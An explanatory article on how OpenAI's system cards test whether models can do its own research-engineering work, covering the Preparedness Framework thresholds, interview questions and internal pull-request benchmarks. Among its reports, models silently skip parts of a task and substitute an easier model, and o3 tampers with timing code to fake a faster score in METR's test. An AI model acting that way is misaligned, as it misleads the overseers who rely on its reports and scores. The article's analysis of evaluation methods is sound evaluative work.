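# How OpenAI's System Cards Test Whether a Model Can Do OpenAI's Own Research Work

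## The High threshold for AI self-improvement and the tests reported for it

OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each of its major models. The card describes how the model responds to harmful requests, how well it resists users who try to trick it, what it does when given software tools, and whether it has certain capabilities that OpenAI considers dangerous, including the ability to do AI research. For each major release, OpenAI states whether the model has reached the High level in a category called AI Self-improvement. It has based this judgment largely on tests that imitate the work of its own research staff or of paid programmers elsewhere.

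These verdicts follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published as *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and updated as *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. In it, OpenAI commits to tracking a short list of capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Version 2 has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A capability reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no ready precedent.

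### The definitions

OpenAI counts a model as High in AI Self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". A research engineer is, roughly, someone who writes, runs and fixes the code that experiments depend on.

The threshold concerns a model's effect on an organisation, which no test of the model alone measures directly. A test can show only whether the model has skills that the assistant in the definition would need. The definition also covers every researcher, so a model that transformed one team's work but changed little for the others would seem to fall short. The baseline is fixed at how researchers worked in 2024, so any help that earlier models had already given by 2025 or 2026 counts towards the threshold, and a new model could cross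 it without being a large step up from its predecessor. OpenAI does not say how much faster research must go, or how to convert a faster pace into the equivalent of an assistant.

A model reaches the Critical level when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either a leading or a lagging indicator is enough. The leading indicator, which OpenAI expects to see early, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models achieved "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and kept up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, compressed to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

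The leading indicator is defined more loosely than the lagging one, which could at least be checked against a calendar. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and argues that if OpenAI means something different in kind by a superhuman research scientist, it should supply the criterion. The objection seems fair as a reading of the threshold's text, which contains no further definition.

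### Why faster research counts as a risk

The framework lists research speed alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks because of its effect on oversight. OpenAI argues that if AI research accelerated sharply, new capabilities and risks would emerge faster too, and its existing practices might then be too slow to identify and reduce those risks. They include the loss of human control over the AI system itself. Faster research would thus cause harm indirectly, through some other capability that arrived before anyone had prepared for it.

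OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk meets five conditions. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of, say, 2021), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Measurability matters most for the tests. A risk counts as measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", which is a demanding standard for a set of coding problems.

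AI Self-improvement became a separate category only in version 2 of the framework. Under version 1, from late 2023 to early 2025, OpenAI reported on a broader category called Model Autonomy, which version 2 divided into three. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range Autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources) became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. Version 2 also dropped the lower grades, Low and Medium, that appear in earlier cards. A Model Autonomy grade from 2024 therefore covers a wider range of capabilities than a self-improvement verdict from 2026, even where both rest on the same test. The card for o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI published in April 2025, was the first under version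 2.

### What a verdict obliges OpenAI to do

The general rule for High is that OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before it deploys the model. For AI Self-improvement, the specific requirement is security controls that meet the High standard. An appendix describes these controls, which include strict limits on who can reach the model, multi-factor authentication, encryption, layered and segmented networks, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock to respond to intrusions, and independent audits. The controls are evidently meant to stop someone from stealing or tampering with the model. Unlike the biological and cyber categories, self-improvement has no added safeguards against misuse by customers.

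Elsewhere, the document also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself causing the harm, for any model rated High in any tracked category. OpenAI also commits to publishing information about the safeguards for any model beyond High.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in the biological and cyber categories but below High in self-improvement. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, those two High ratings already require the same security standard and the same kind of misalignment report as a High rating in self-improvement, so a third High would have added almost no formal duties. But OpenAI also describes High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and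 security that Critical would demand. A late High rating would leave less time for that work.

Reaching Critical has a much heavier consequence than reaching High, because OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not contain that standard. Its appendices describe safeguards only for High, a gap criticized in the essay mentioned above. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

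### Who decides

The process starts with what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, automated tests it can run on every covered model. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff compile the results, and anything that should affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached the capability level, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study with human experts or an assessment by an outside organisation.

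The group always applies what OpenAI calls holistic judgment to all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, rather than relying on scores alone. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group "may conclude" that it lacks High capability.

The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, decides. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board of directors oversees leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. The framework allows the company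 to redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. A system card is therefore a public summary of an internal report, written by the company that built the model, designed the tests and made the decision.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whether or not the team remains, the verdict on whether a model reaches the High threshold officially goes through the Safety Advisory Group.

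### Has OpenAI revised the framework since August 2026?

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate governance document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face, and OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework and that it "will evolve" the document. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* went further and described a rewrite already in progress.

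No third version of the Preparedness Framework had appeared by early December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the framework on 1 September and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes capability thresholds that all AI developers would share, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but it does not change OpenAI's own definitions. The April 2025 definitions of High and Critical, quoted above, are therefore the latest public ones and the ones to hold OpenAI to, though the company may be using an internal draft.

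The Astra episode is also the only precedent for how OpenAI handles a Critical rating. In 2025 the company had expected its public framework to change by then, but it had not, so OpenAI specified the new safeguards in other documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls until that work complied, and then released the model. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would handle a Critical rating in self-improvement the same way, because in that category the danger lies in the research process itself.

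### Terms used in the tests

Many of the tests start from a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code that colleagues review before they merge it. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by a model at one task. *Hidden tests* are automatic checks of the submitted code that the model cannot see while it works, so it cannot write code to fit the checks instead of solving the problem. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. *Saturation* occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools and computing budget to draw out a model's full ability.

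Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so OpenAI commits to testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. Even then, it treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model may later prove able to do.

Scores come in two main forms. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and *pass@k* the share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. The difference can be very large. Suppose that a model solves a certain task in 20% of independent attempts. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.8 and fails ten in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The probability of at least one success in ten is therefore

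1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. In general, with a success rate of *p* per attempt, the figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This holds for one task, but quite different patterns of results can produce the same average over many tasks. A model that solves a fifth of the tasks every time and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 20%. A second model that solves every task one time in five has the same pass@1 but an expected pass@10 of 89%. The second model is the more useful assistant only if someone can tell which of the ten attempts is right. Hidden tests do that automatically in an evaluation, but in live research a person often has to do it, and checking may take as much effort as the work itself.

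### The tests and the cards that report them

OpenAI has replaced its tests several times as models improved. It made the largest change with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, when it introduced a set of five tests that it used again for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks. It also says that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated and that a review found some problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The company has since added appendices to the Astra card for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and for an agent product called dots.

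| Test | What it asks of the model | Kind of evidence | First and last cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer interview | Answer questions from OpenAI's own hiring process | Knowledge and short coding exercises, as in an examination | From o1-preview (September 2024); not in GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes that OpenAI staff once made | Past internal work with a known solution | From the Model Autonomy period; not in GPT-6 Astra |
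| SWE-Lancer | Complete freelance software jobs | Outside work with a market price | From February 2025; not in GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Diagnose 20 problems that each cost an OpenAI project at least a day | Past research failures with a known cause | From 2025; replaced by the GPT-5.6 set |
| Monorepo-Bench | Make pull-request-style changes in a large internal code repository | Past internal work with a known solution | 2026 cards; replaced by the GPT-5.6 set |
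| Internal Research Debugging Evaluation | Find and resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI experiments | Past research failures that took experienced staff hours to days | GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs (kernels) for OpenAI's own hardware | Measured gain in speed over a baseline | GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model on one GPU | Measured gain in training time | GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra |
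| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing open model within five hours on one GPU | Measured gain on standard benchmarks | GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank against a reference set of strong solutions | GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra; the original MLE-Bench dates from 2024 |

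## Examination questions: OpenAI's research engineer interview

OpenAI's interviews for research engineers include short programming problems and questions about machine learning. By September 2024 OpenAI was also giving its models questions from the same source. Seven months later the best models were solving nearly all the programming problems, though OpenAI still rated them below High.

### The questions and the grading

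In the card for o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models, OpenAI (2024) described 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems that staff had created from an internal question bank. The April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini gave the same numbers. OpenAI classed the skill tested as "basic short horizon ML [machine learning] expertise". The coding problems "match problems given in OpenAI interviews". The multiple-choice questions resemble the interview less, because staff derived them from interview topics, and a human candidate would presumably have to explain an answer instead of picking one from a list.

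Each coding problem comes with unit tests, which are automatic checks that run a program and compare its output with the correct output. The model can read these tests, just as a candidate can. Anyone using the model could therefore generate 128 programs, run the tests on all of them and submit one that passed, which is why OpenAI reported pass@128 alongside pass@1. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, the model cannot see the tests, and OpenAI treated pass@1 as the main score.

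The reasoning is sound, but 128 attempts can make a weak model look strong. A model that solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128. A human candidate can run the visible tests too, but has time to try only a handful of versions in an hour, so pass@1 is the fairer comparison with a person. OpenAI also mentions no hidden tests for these problems, and if the visible tests alone decide the grade, a program could pass them and still fail on other inputs.

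For the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI used a majority vote called consensus@32, in which the model answers the same question 32 times and its most common answer counts. Voting makes the model's more frequent answer even more likely to be the final one. If a model chose the right option 60% of the time and one particular wrong option the other 40%, the vote would be right about 87% of the time, but with the proportions reversed, it would be right only about 13% of the time. Unlike picking the best of 128 programs, voting doesn't require a way to check the answers, so a user could do it for any question by running the model 32 times.

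### The scores

The card for o1-preview and o1-mini gives multiple-choice scores for each model before and after OpenAI added its safety measures, but its coding chart has no value labels. In the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) stated only how far the model had beaten GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. Later figures come from the o3-mini card, which gives a coding score of 92%; the *Deep research system card*, which covers an agent that searches the web and writes reports; and the *GPT-4.5 system card*. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI described the results in words.

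| Model | Date of card | Multiple choice | Coding | Grade for autonomy or self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | September 2024 | 59.8% | No figure | Not graded in this card |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 73.7% before safety measures, 77.3% after | No figure | Low |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 80.4% before safety measures, 76.8% after | 15 points above GPT-4o (before safety measures) | Low |
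| o1 | December 2024 | 18 points above GPT-4o; 80% in the GPT-4.5 card | 10 points above GPT-4o | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 80% in the GPT-4.5 card | 92% | Medium |
| Deep research (with browsing) | February 2025 | 78% | 79% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 80% | 79% | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Similar to o1 | "Near-perfect" | Below High |

The multiple-choice scores rose by about 17 points between GPT-4o and o1-preview and then hardly moved. Differences among the later models are too small to interpret. If the 97 questions were a random sample of everything OpenAI might ask, a score of 80% would have a standard error of

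√(0.8 × 0.2 / 97) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. Comparing models on the same questions is somewhat more precise than that, but the safety measures themselves give a sense of the noise: o1-mini gained 3.6 points when OpenAI added them and o1-preview lost 3.6, which in each case is three or four questions. OpenAI does not explain why scores stopped near 80%. Some of the remaining questions may have been truly hard, and others may have had debatable answers.

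With only 18 coding problems, the 13 points between GPT-4.5 and o3-mini amount to little more than two problems.

The scores also seem to have had little influence on the grades, even in early 2025, when the interview was still the first test listed in the autonomy section. Deep research and GPT-4.5 tied on coding and were two points apart on multiple choice, yet OpenAI graded deep research Medium and GPT-4.5 Low. It attributed the Medium grade to SWE-bench Verified, on which deep research scored 68% and GPT-4.5 38%.

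### Saturation and retirement

In an April 2025 system card, OpenAI wrote of the coding problems, "It seems this evaluation is saturated." The multiple-choice questions had also stopped distinguishing one model from the next, though scores had levelled off well below 100%. In the same card, OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High because they performed poorly on more realistic and open-ended tasks.

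OpenAI apparently used the questions for at least one more card, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July 2025 for a model that can operate a browser and run code. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue on an MIT website, lists research engineer interview questions among that model's autonomy tests. The model's results were probably close to o3's, since AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the card by a site that follows AI companies' safety work, found similar performance across OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. By December 2025, in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI opened the self-improvement section with internal pull requests instead of the interview, which had previously come first. OpenAI therefore seems to have dropped the interview in the second half of 2025, probably because of saturation.

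### Why an interview works for people

The test is appealing because OpenAI defines High by comparison with a mid-career research engineer, and it already relies on these questions to help decide which research engineers to hire. A model that answers them as well as a successful candidate seems to have met the company's own standard.

But a hiring interview is useful because people who answer the questions well usually have other skills that the questions don't test. Someone who can explain how to debug a neural network has usually spent years training such networks, and has probably learned along the way to keep a project going for weeks, to ask a colleague when stuck and to distrust a result that looks too good. The interviewer can infer those skills from the person's knowledge. If a model acquired the same knowledge from text, separate evidence is needed to show that it has those skills.

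A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 30% of applicants could do the job, that 80% of those pass the interview, and that 20% of the others pass too. The probability that someone who passes could do the job is then

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63,

so a pass roughly doubles the employer's confidence. The increase comes from how rarely unsuitable people pass. Among models, systems that cannot do the job may pass much more often, because their training includes vast amounts of technical writing and code. If they passed 80% of the time as well, a pass would leave the probability exactly where it began, at 30%.

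Besides the interview questions, OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini longer jobs to carry out on a computer, such as setting up a server running a language model called Mistral 7B. The automatic grader occasionally passed their work. When people inspected those attempts, they found that the models had left out major parts of the job without saying so. In several attempts, a model had used an easier language model instead of Mistral 7B. An engineer who could answer three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions would probably know that this did not complete the job. OpenAI reported the same behaviour from o1 and o3-mini.

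The ranking of models is another reason for doubt. o3-mini beat deep research on the coding questions by 92% to 79%, but OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 0% on the internal pull requests covered in the next section, where deep research did better than any earlier model. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini failed largely because it called its software tools in the wrong format. If so, the zero probably understates its programming ability, but it also reflects a weakness that hardly any human candidate would have and that the interview questions did not reveal.

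The 115 questions cover only part of the interview, although OpenAI described them as measuring a model's ability to pass its research engineer "interview loop", the full series of interviews a candidate goes through. According to the University of Miami's *Get a job at OpenAI interview process and top questions* (2025), that process also includes a system design round and questions about how candidates balance conflicting priorities or recover from a mistake. A model could answer those fluently too, but it has no work history for an interviewer to ask about.

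### One hour and one year

OpenAI acknowledged the biggest limitation in every card from o1-preview to o3. It noted that an interview question takes about an hour while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year, so a strong score "does not necessarily imply that models generalize to longer horizon tasks". A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so an hour-long question is less than 1% of the length of even the shortest project in that range.

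Small error rates matter much more over a month-long project. If the project consists of 160 one-hour steps that must all succeed, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake would complete it with probability 0.99^160, or about 20%. At 92% per step, the coding score of o3-mini, the probability falls to about two in a million. The odds are better on real projects because engineers find their mistakes and go back to fix them. But a self-contained problem that comes with its tests does not require the skill of finding mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

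The job also differs in kind from the interview questions. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that automates research workflows, designs evaluations and trains models to develop abilities they lack. Someone doing this work has to decide what to build and what would count as success, whereas OpenAI had already made both decisions in the interview questions.

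### Leaked questions

A model's training data could also have included the answers. In February 2025 OpenAI considered both sets uncontaminated but acknowledged that some of its technical interview questions might have leaked online. In an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where people review employers and interviews, one OpenAI candidate reported being asked why layer normalisation works better than batch normalisation in transformers (both keep the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range). Exponent, a company that helps people prepare for interviews, offers "real example questions" in its *OpenAI Research Engineer Interview Guide*, which draws on reports from candidates and interviewers. It is unclear whether any of these questions are among the 115, and the posts that have dates are from 2025 and 2026, too late to have affected the earliest models.

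OpenAI partly checked whether answers had leaked by running the deep research model with and without web access. Browsing raised its multiple-choice score by two points, or about two questions, and its coding score was lower with browsing, so the model evidently was not finding an answer key online. The comparison cannot rule out the more worrying possibility that answers were already in the training data, because a memorised answer would help equally in both conditions.

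The flat multiple-choice scores are weak evidence against a large leak, because newer models with later training data should have kept improving if the answers had been circulating widely. This argument does not apply to the coding problems, where scores rose almost to the maximum.

Even without a leak, much of the material would have been familiar. Many courses and papers explain the answer to the normalisation question, and a model can reproduce a good explanation without being able to apply it to a training run that has gone wrong. A human candidate may also have memorised the explanation, but an interviewer can check with a follow-up question.

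### What a pass or a failure could establish

OpenAI published the models' results without a pass mark or scores from human candidates. A score of 80% on the multiple-choice set might be outstanding for a person, or it might be lower than most people OpenAI hires would get. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that a model performs like a successful candidate, even on these questions.

Even if the later scores count as a pass, they show only that a model knows a lot about machine learning and can write short, well-specified programs. A research assistant would need both abilities. The scores don't show whether the model could use them over weeks in an unfamiliar codebase without someone setting each task, and the High threshold depends heavily on that.

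A failure would have been more informative. It could have supported a rule-out, an argument that a model lacks a capability because it fails a test that any model with the capability should pass. It is hard to imagine a highly performant engineering assistant that cannot solve hour-long problems like those OpenAI gives applicants. The generous scoring strengthens this argument, because a model that failed a coding problem 128 times while able to see the tests probably could not solve it. Poor prompting or a refusal could still produce a false failure, so OpenAI would have had to check for those. Missing some of the multiple-choice questions would matter less, because an assistant can look facts up.

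By April 2025, OpenAI's best models no longer failed the coding problems, so the problems could not show that a model was below the High capability threshold. OpenAI had to use harder tests to make that case.

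## Repeating past work: internal pull requests and Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI had been using one of those harder tests, OpenAI PRs, since January 2025. In it, a model has to make a change that an employee once made to OpenAI's code, so the tasks come from actual work rather than interview questions. OpenAI describes the test as a way to measure "if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer".

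### One attempt, step by step

OpenAI takes each task from a pull request, a code change that an employee proposed in one of its internal repositories. The evaluation software restores the code to its state just before the employee's change. The model then receives a prompt, written by a person, that describes the required change. It works as an agent, using command-line tools and Python to edit the files. When it finishes, hidden tests written for that task run on the edited code, and the attempt succeeds only if all of them pass.

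Imagine a program that trains a model and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, every thousand steps. The disk keeps filling up, so an employee adds an option to keep only the newest few checkpoints plus the best one. The prompt describes that option, and five hidden tests check that the program:

- keeps every checkpoint if nobody sets the option
- keeps exactly the three newest, plus the best, if the option is set to three
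- never deletes the best checkpoint, however old it is
- rejects a negative number
- still deletes old checkpoints correctly after a crash and a restart

Suppose the model's code tracks checkpoints in a list in the computer's memory. It passes the first four tests. After a restart the list is empty, so the program never deletes the files already on the disk. It fails the fifth test, and the submission scores zero, as if the model had done nothing. A colleague who noticed the problem in review could explain it in one sentence, and the fix might take ten minutes.

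Requiring a model to pass every test can make a capable model look much weaker. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The real figure would probably be higher, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to fail several tests at once. The requirement is still reasonable, because training runs do crash, and a program that fills the disk after every restart hasn't solved the original problem.

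The grading is fair only if the prompt tells the model everything that the tests check. If the prompt in the example did not mention negative numbers, a model might sensibly treat −1 as "keep everything", a common convention, and fail the fourth test. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to remove tasks with vague descriptions or overly specific tests from an older public set. OpenAI's internal test also had grading errors in a minority of tasks. OpenAI changed its infrastructure to correct them for o3-mini and later models, and estimated that the fix might raise earlier models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

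OpenAI also mentions hints written by people, but doesn't say whether the model saw them in the reported runs. If the model did see them, the scores would overstate what it can do from the prompt alone.

### The scores

The test first appears in the o3-mini card in January 2025, with o1 and GPT-4o for comparison. It is not in the list of autonomy tests that OpenAI published with o1 the month before.

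| Model | Date of card | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | OpenAI PRs | 0%, both before and after safety measures |
| Deep research (without browsing) | February 2025 | OpenAI PRs | Highest so far, "30%" above o1 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | OpenAI PRs | 39% |
| o3 | April 2025 | OpenAI PRs | 44% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | OpenAI PRs | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Monorepo-Bench | Slightly above the comparison models |

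The 30% in the deep research card almost certainly means percentage points, because in the same card OpenAI described that model's 68% on SWE-bench Verified as "an uplift of 20%" over o1's 48%. In April, OpenAI described o3's 44% as the highest score on the pull-request test, so deep research presumably scored between 30% and 44%, and o1 no more than 14%.

The o3 result is much lower than the model's 71% on SWE-bench Verified, which came from a version trained not to refuse requests. In both evaluations, the model must change existing code, and hidden tests grade the change. The internal changes may have been harder, or the unfamiliar codebase may have been the problem. OpenAI also considered SWE-bench Verified contaminated, so the public score may have been too high.

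OpenAI kept using the test through late 2025, including it in the November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and the December card for GPT-5.2-Codex. In the December card, OpenAI reported that the new model tied with GPT-5.2 Thinking, but did not give a percentage in the text. The tie is a little surprising, since the Codex version was built for programming. The remaining failures may have had little to do with programming skill. For example, the tasks might have had unclear prompts or depended on unwritten habits of OpenAI's staff that neither model could know. The tie could also be due to chance, and the result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

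### Why o3-mini scored zero

Badly formatted tool calls probably caused o3-mini's score of zero, which is a good example of how weak elicitation can look like weak ability. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model often tried to run commands with a bash tool, which did not exist in the test environment, instead of using Python. The model often repeated this mistake even after OpenAI gave it several examples of the right format and repeatedly told it that its own was wrong. OpenAI thought the resulting long conversations probably hurt its performance further.

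Another result in the same card shows how much a model's score can depend on the software used with it. On SWE-bench Verified, the release version of o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, a public program that uses a model to generate code changes. A slightly different version scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files. Most of the 22-point difference presumably came from the tools, because the two versions were so similar.

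OpenAI does not mention giving o3-mini a working bash tool, the obvious fix for the pull-request test. A company that wanted to use the model for real programming would probably have tried that early on. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well o3-mini could have changed OpenAI's code with suitable tools.

Statistical error bars cannot reveal this kind of problem. OpenAI calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the model's attempts and measuring how much the score varies. If every attempt failed, every sample scores 0% and the error bar has no width. OpenAI warns that its method can make error bars too narrow near 0%, but even a perfect method would only measure how the model performs with the same unsuitable tools.

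A safety test that underestimates a model is more dangerous than one that overestimates it. Because o3-mini did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research, OpenAI concluded that it seemed to lack the research abilities needed for a High rating. OpenAI PRs was the test it had labelled "Real world ML research tasks". The model's zero on that test was poor evidence for the conclusion, but the conclusion was probably still correct, since o3 did far better three months later and OpenAI rated it below High too.

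Tool problems may also have held back o1. It did not support running code or editing files when OpenAI released it, and on other tests OpenAI had to add outside software to make up for this. Some of the 30 points that deep research gained over o1 may reflect better use of tools. OpenAI also credited o3 and o4-mini with improvements in tool use and in following instructions. These are real abilities that a research assistant needs, but a tool problem that a user could quickly fix should not count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

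### Is Monorepo-Bench the same test?

By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced OpenAI PRs with Monorepo-Bench in its list of self-improvement tests. A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code for many projects, so a change to one can easily break another.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the earlier description almost word for word. The model starts from an earlier state of the code, edits it with the same kinds of tools, and must pass all the hidden tests. People still write the prompts, tests and hints.

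The differences are small but could matter. OpenAI used to say that it took its tasks "directly from internal OpenAI pull requests" and that employees had made the original changes. The GPT-5.4 card omits both statements and refers to "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. OpenAI also changed the label from "Real world ML research tasks" to "Real-world software engineering/research-engineering tasks".

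OpenAI does not say in that card whether Monorepo-Bench is a new set of tasks or the old set with a new name. The reference to one large repository suggests that OpenAI at least changed the selection, and "pull-request style" could mean that staff adapted some tasks or wrote new ones. But OpenAI may only have reworded its description of the old test. Scores from the two tests therefore shouldn't go on the same trend line. A model that scored 60% on Monorepo-Bench would not necessarily be better than o3, which scored 44% on OpenAI PRs, because the Monorepo-Bench tasks might be easier.

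OpenAI reported only a slight gain for GPT-5.4 over the comparison models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published a month earlier, called GPT-5.3-Codex the most capable agentic coding model to date and rated it below High in self-improvement. A small difference between releases so close together is unsurprising.

### Saturation by 2026

OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench in July 2026, and in the GPT-6 Astra card it gave the benchmark's approaching saturation as one of the reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI's best model failed more than half of the internal pull requests it attempted. Fifteen months later, its models had become so good at the same general kind of work that OpenAI needed another test, which is considerable progress even if the two sets of tasks differ. These tests give little reason to think that the newest models cannot make a well-described change to a large, private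 codebase, and OpenAI can no longer use the tests to show that a model is below High.

A test can be saturated at a score well below 100%, because some of its tasks may be impossible to pass. OpenAI's experience with public tests suggests that this can be a large problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited that set and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If 30% of the tasks in a set rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score only 70%. Models that reached 70% would seem to have stopped improving, even though they had solved every task that could be solved.

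### What private code prevents

The greatest strength of both tests is their use of private code. Public benchmarks tend to end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because it believed they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI's internal code changes cannot have entered training data from the web in the same way. In February 2025, the company described the pull-request tasks as uncontaminated.

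OpenAI gave that assurance for one model, however, and did not repeat it for this test in the GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.4 cards. OpenAI can train models on its own code, which would be an obvious way to make them more useful to its engineers. A model trained on a later version of the repository might have seen the finished change that the test asks for. There is no public evidence that this happened. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of data that outsiders can collect, but the public has to rely on OpenAI to exclude them from training data drawn from its own code.

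OpenAI also kept the models offline in OpenAI PRs to keep its code from leaking onto the internet. This prevents a model from looking up a solution. It also prevents the model from consulting public documentation as a human engineer would, so the scores may be somewhat lower than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's hidden tests run after the model has finished, which should make another kind of cheating much harder: tampering with the code that measures the score. In the o3 card, OpenAI summarized work by METR, a research nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems. METR asked o3 to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, the model tampered with the scoring code, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no elapsed time.

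### Work that comes with instructions

As with the interview questions, someone else has already decided what the model should build. In the checkpoint example, someone had noticed that the disk was filling up, traced the problem to old checkpoints, and decided to delete them rather than buy more storage, but keep the best one. These decisions may have taken longer than writing the code, and another engineer might have solved the problem differently.

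Every task also has a solution, because someone at OpenAI has already made the change. A researcher trying to speed up a training program does not know whether it can go any faster. Knowing when to give up is an important part of the job, and tasks drawn from completed changes do not test it.

The need for automatic grading further narrows the selection of tasks. Testing whether a new training method improves a model is much harder than testing whether a program deletes the right files, because it may take days of computing and give an ambiguous result. OpenAI does not explain how it selected its tasks, but hidden tests probably favour ordinary software changes over experimental ones. The "software engineering/research-engineering" label on Monorepo-Bench therefore seems more accurate than the earlier "ML research".

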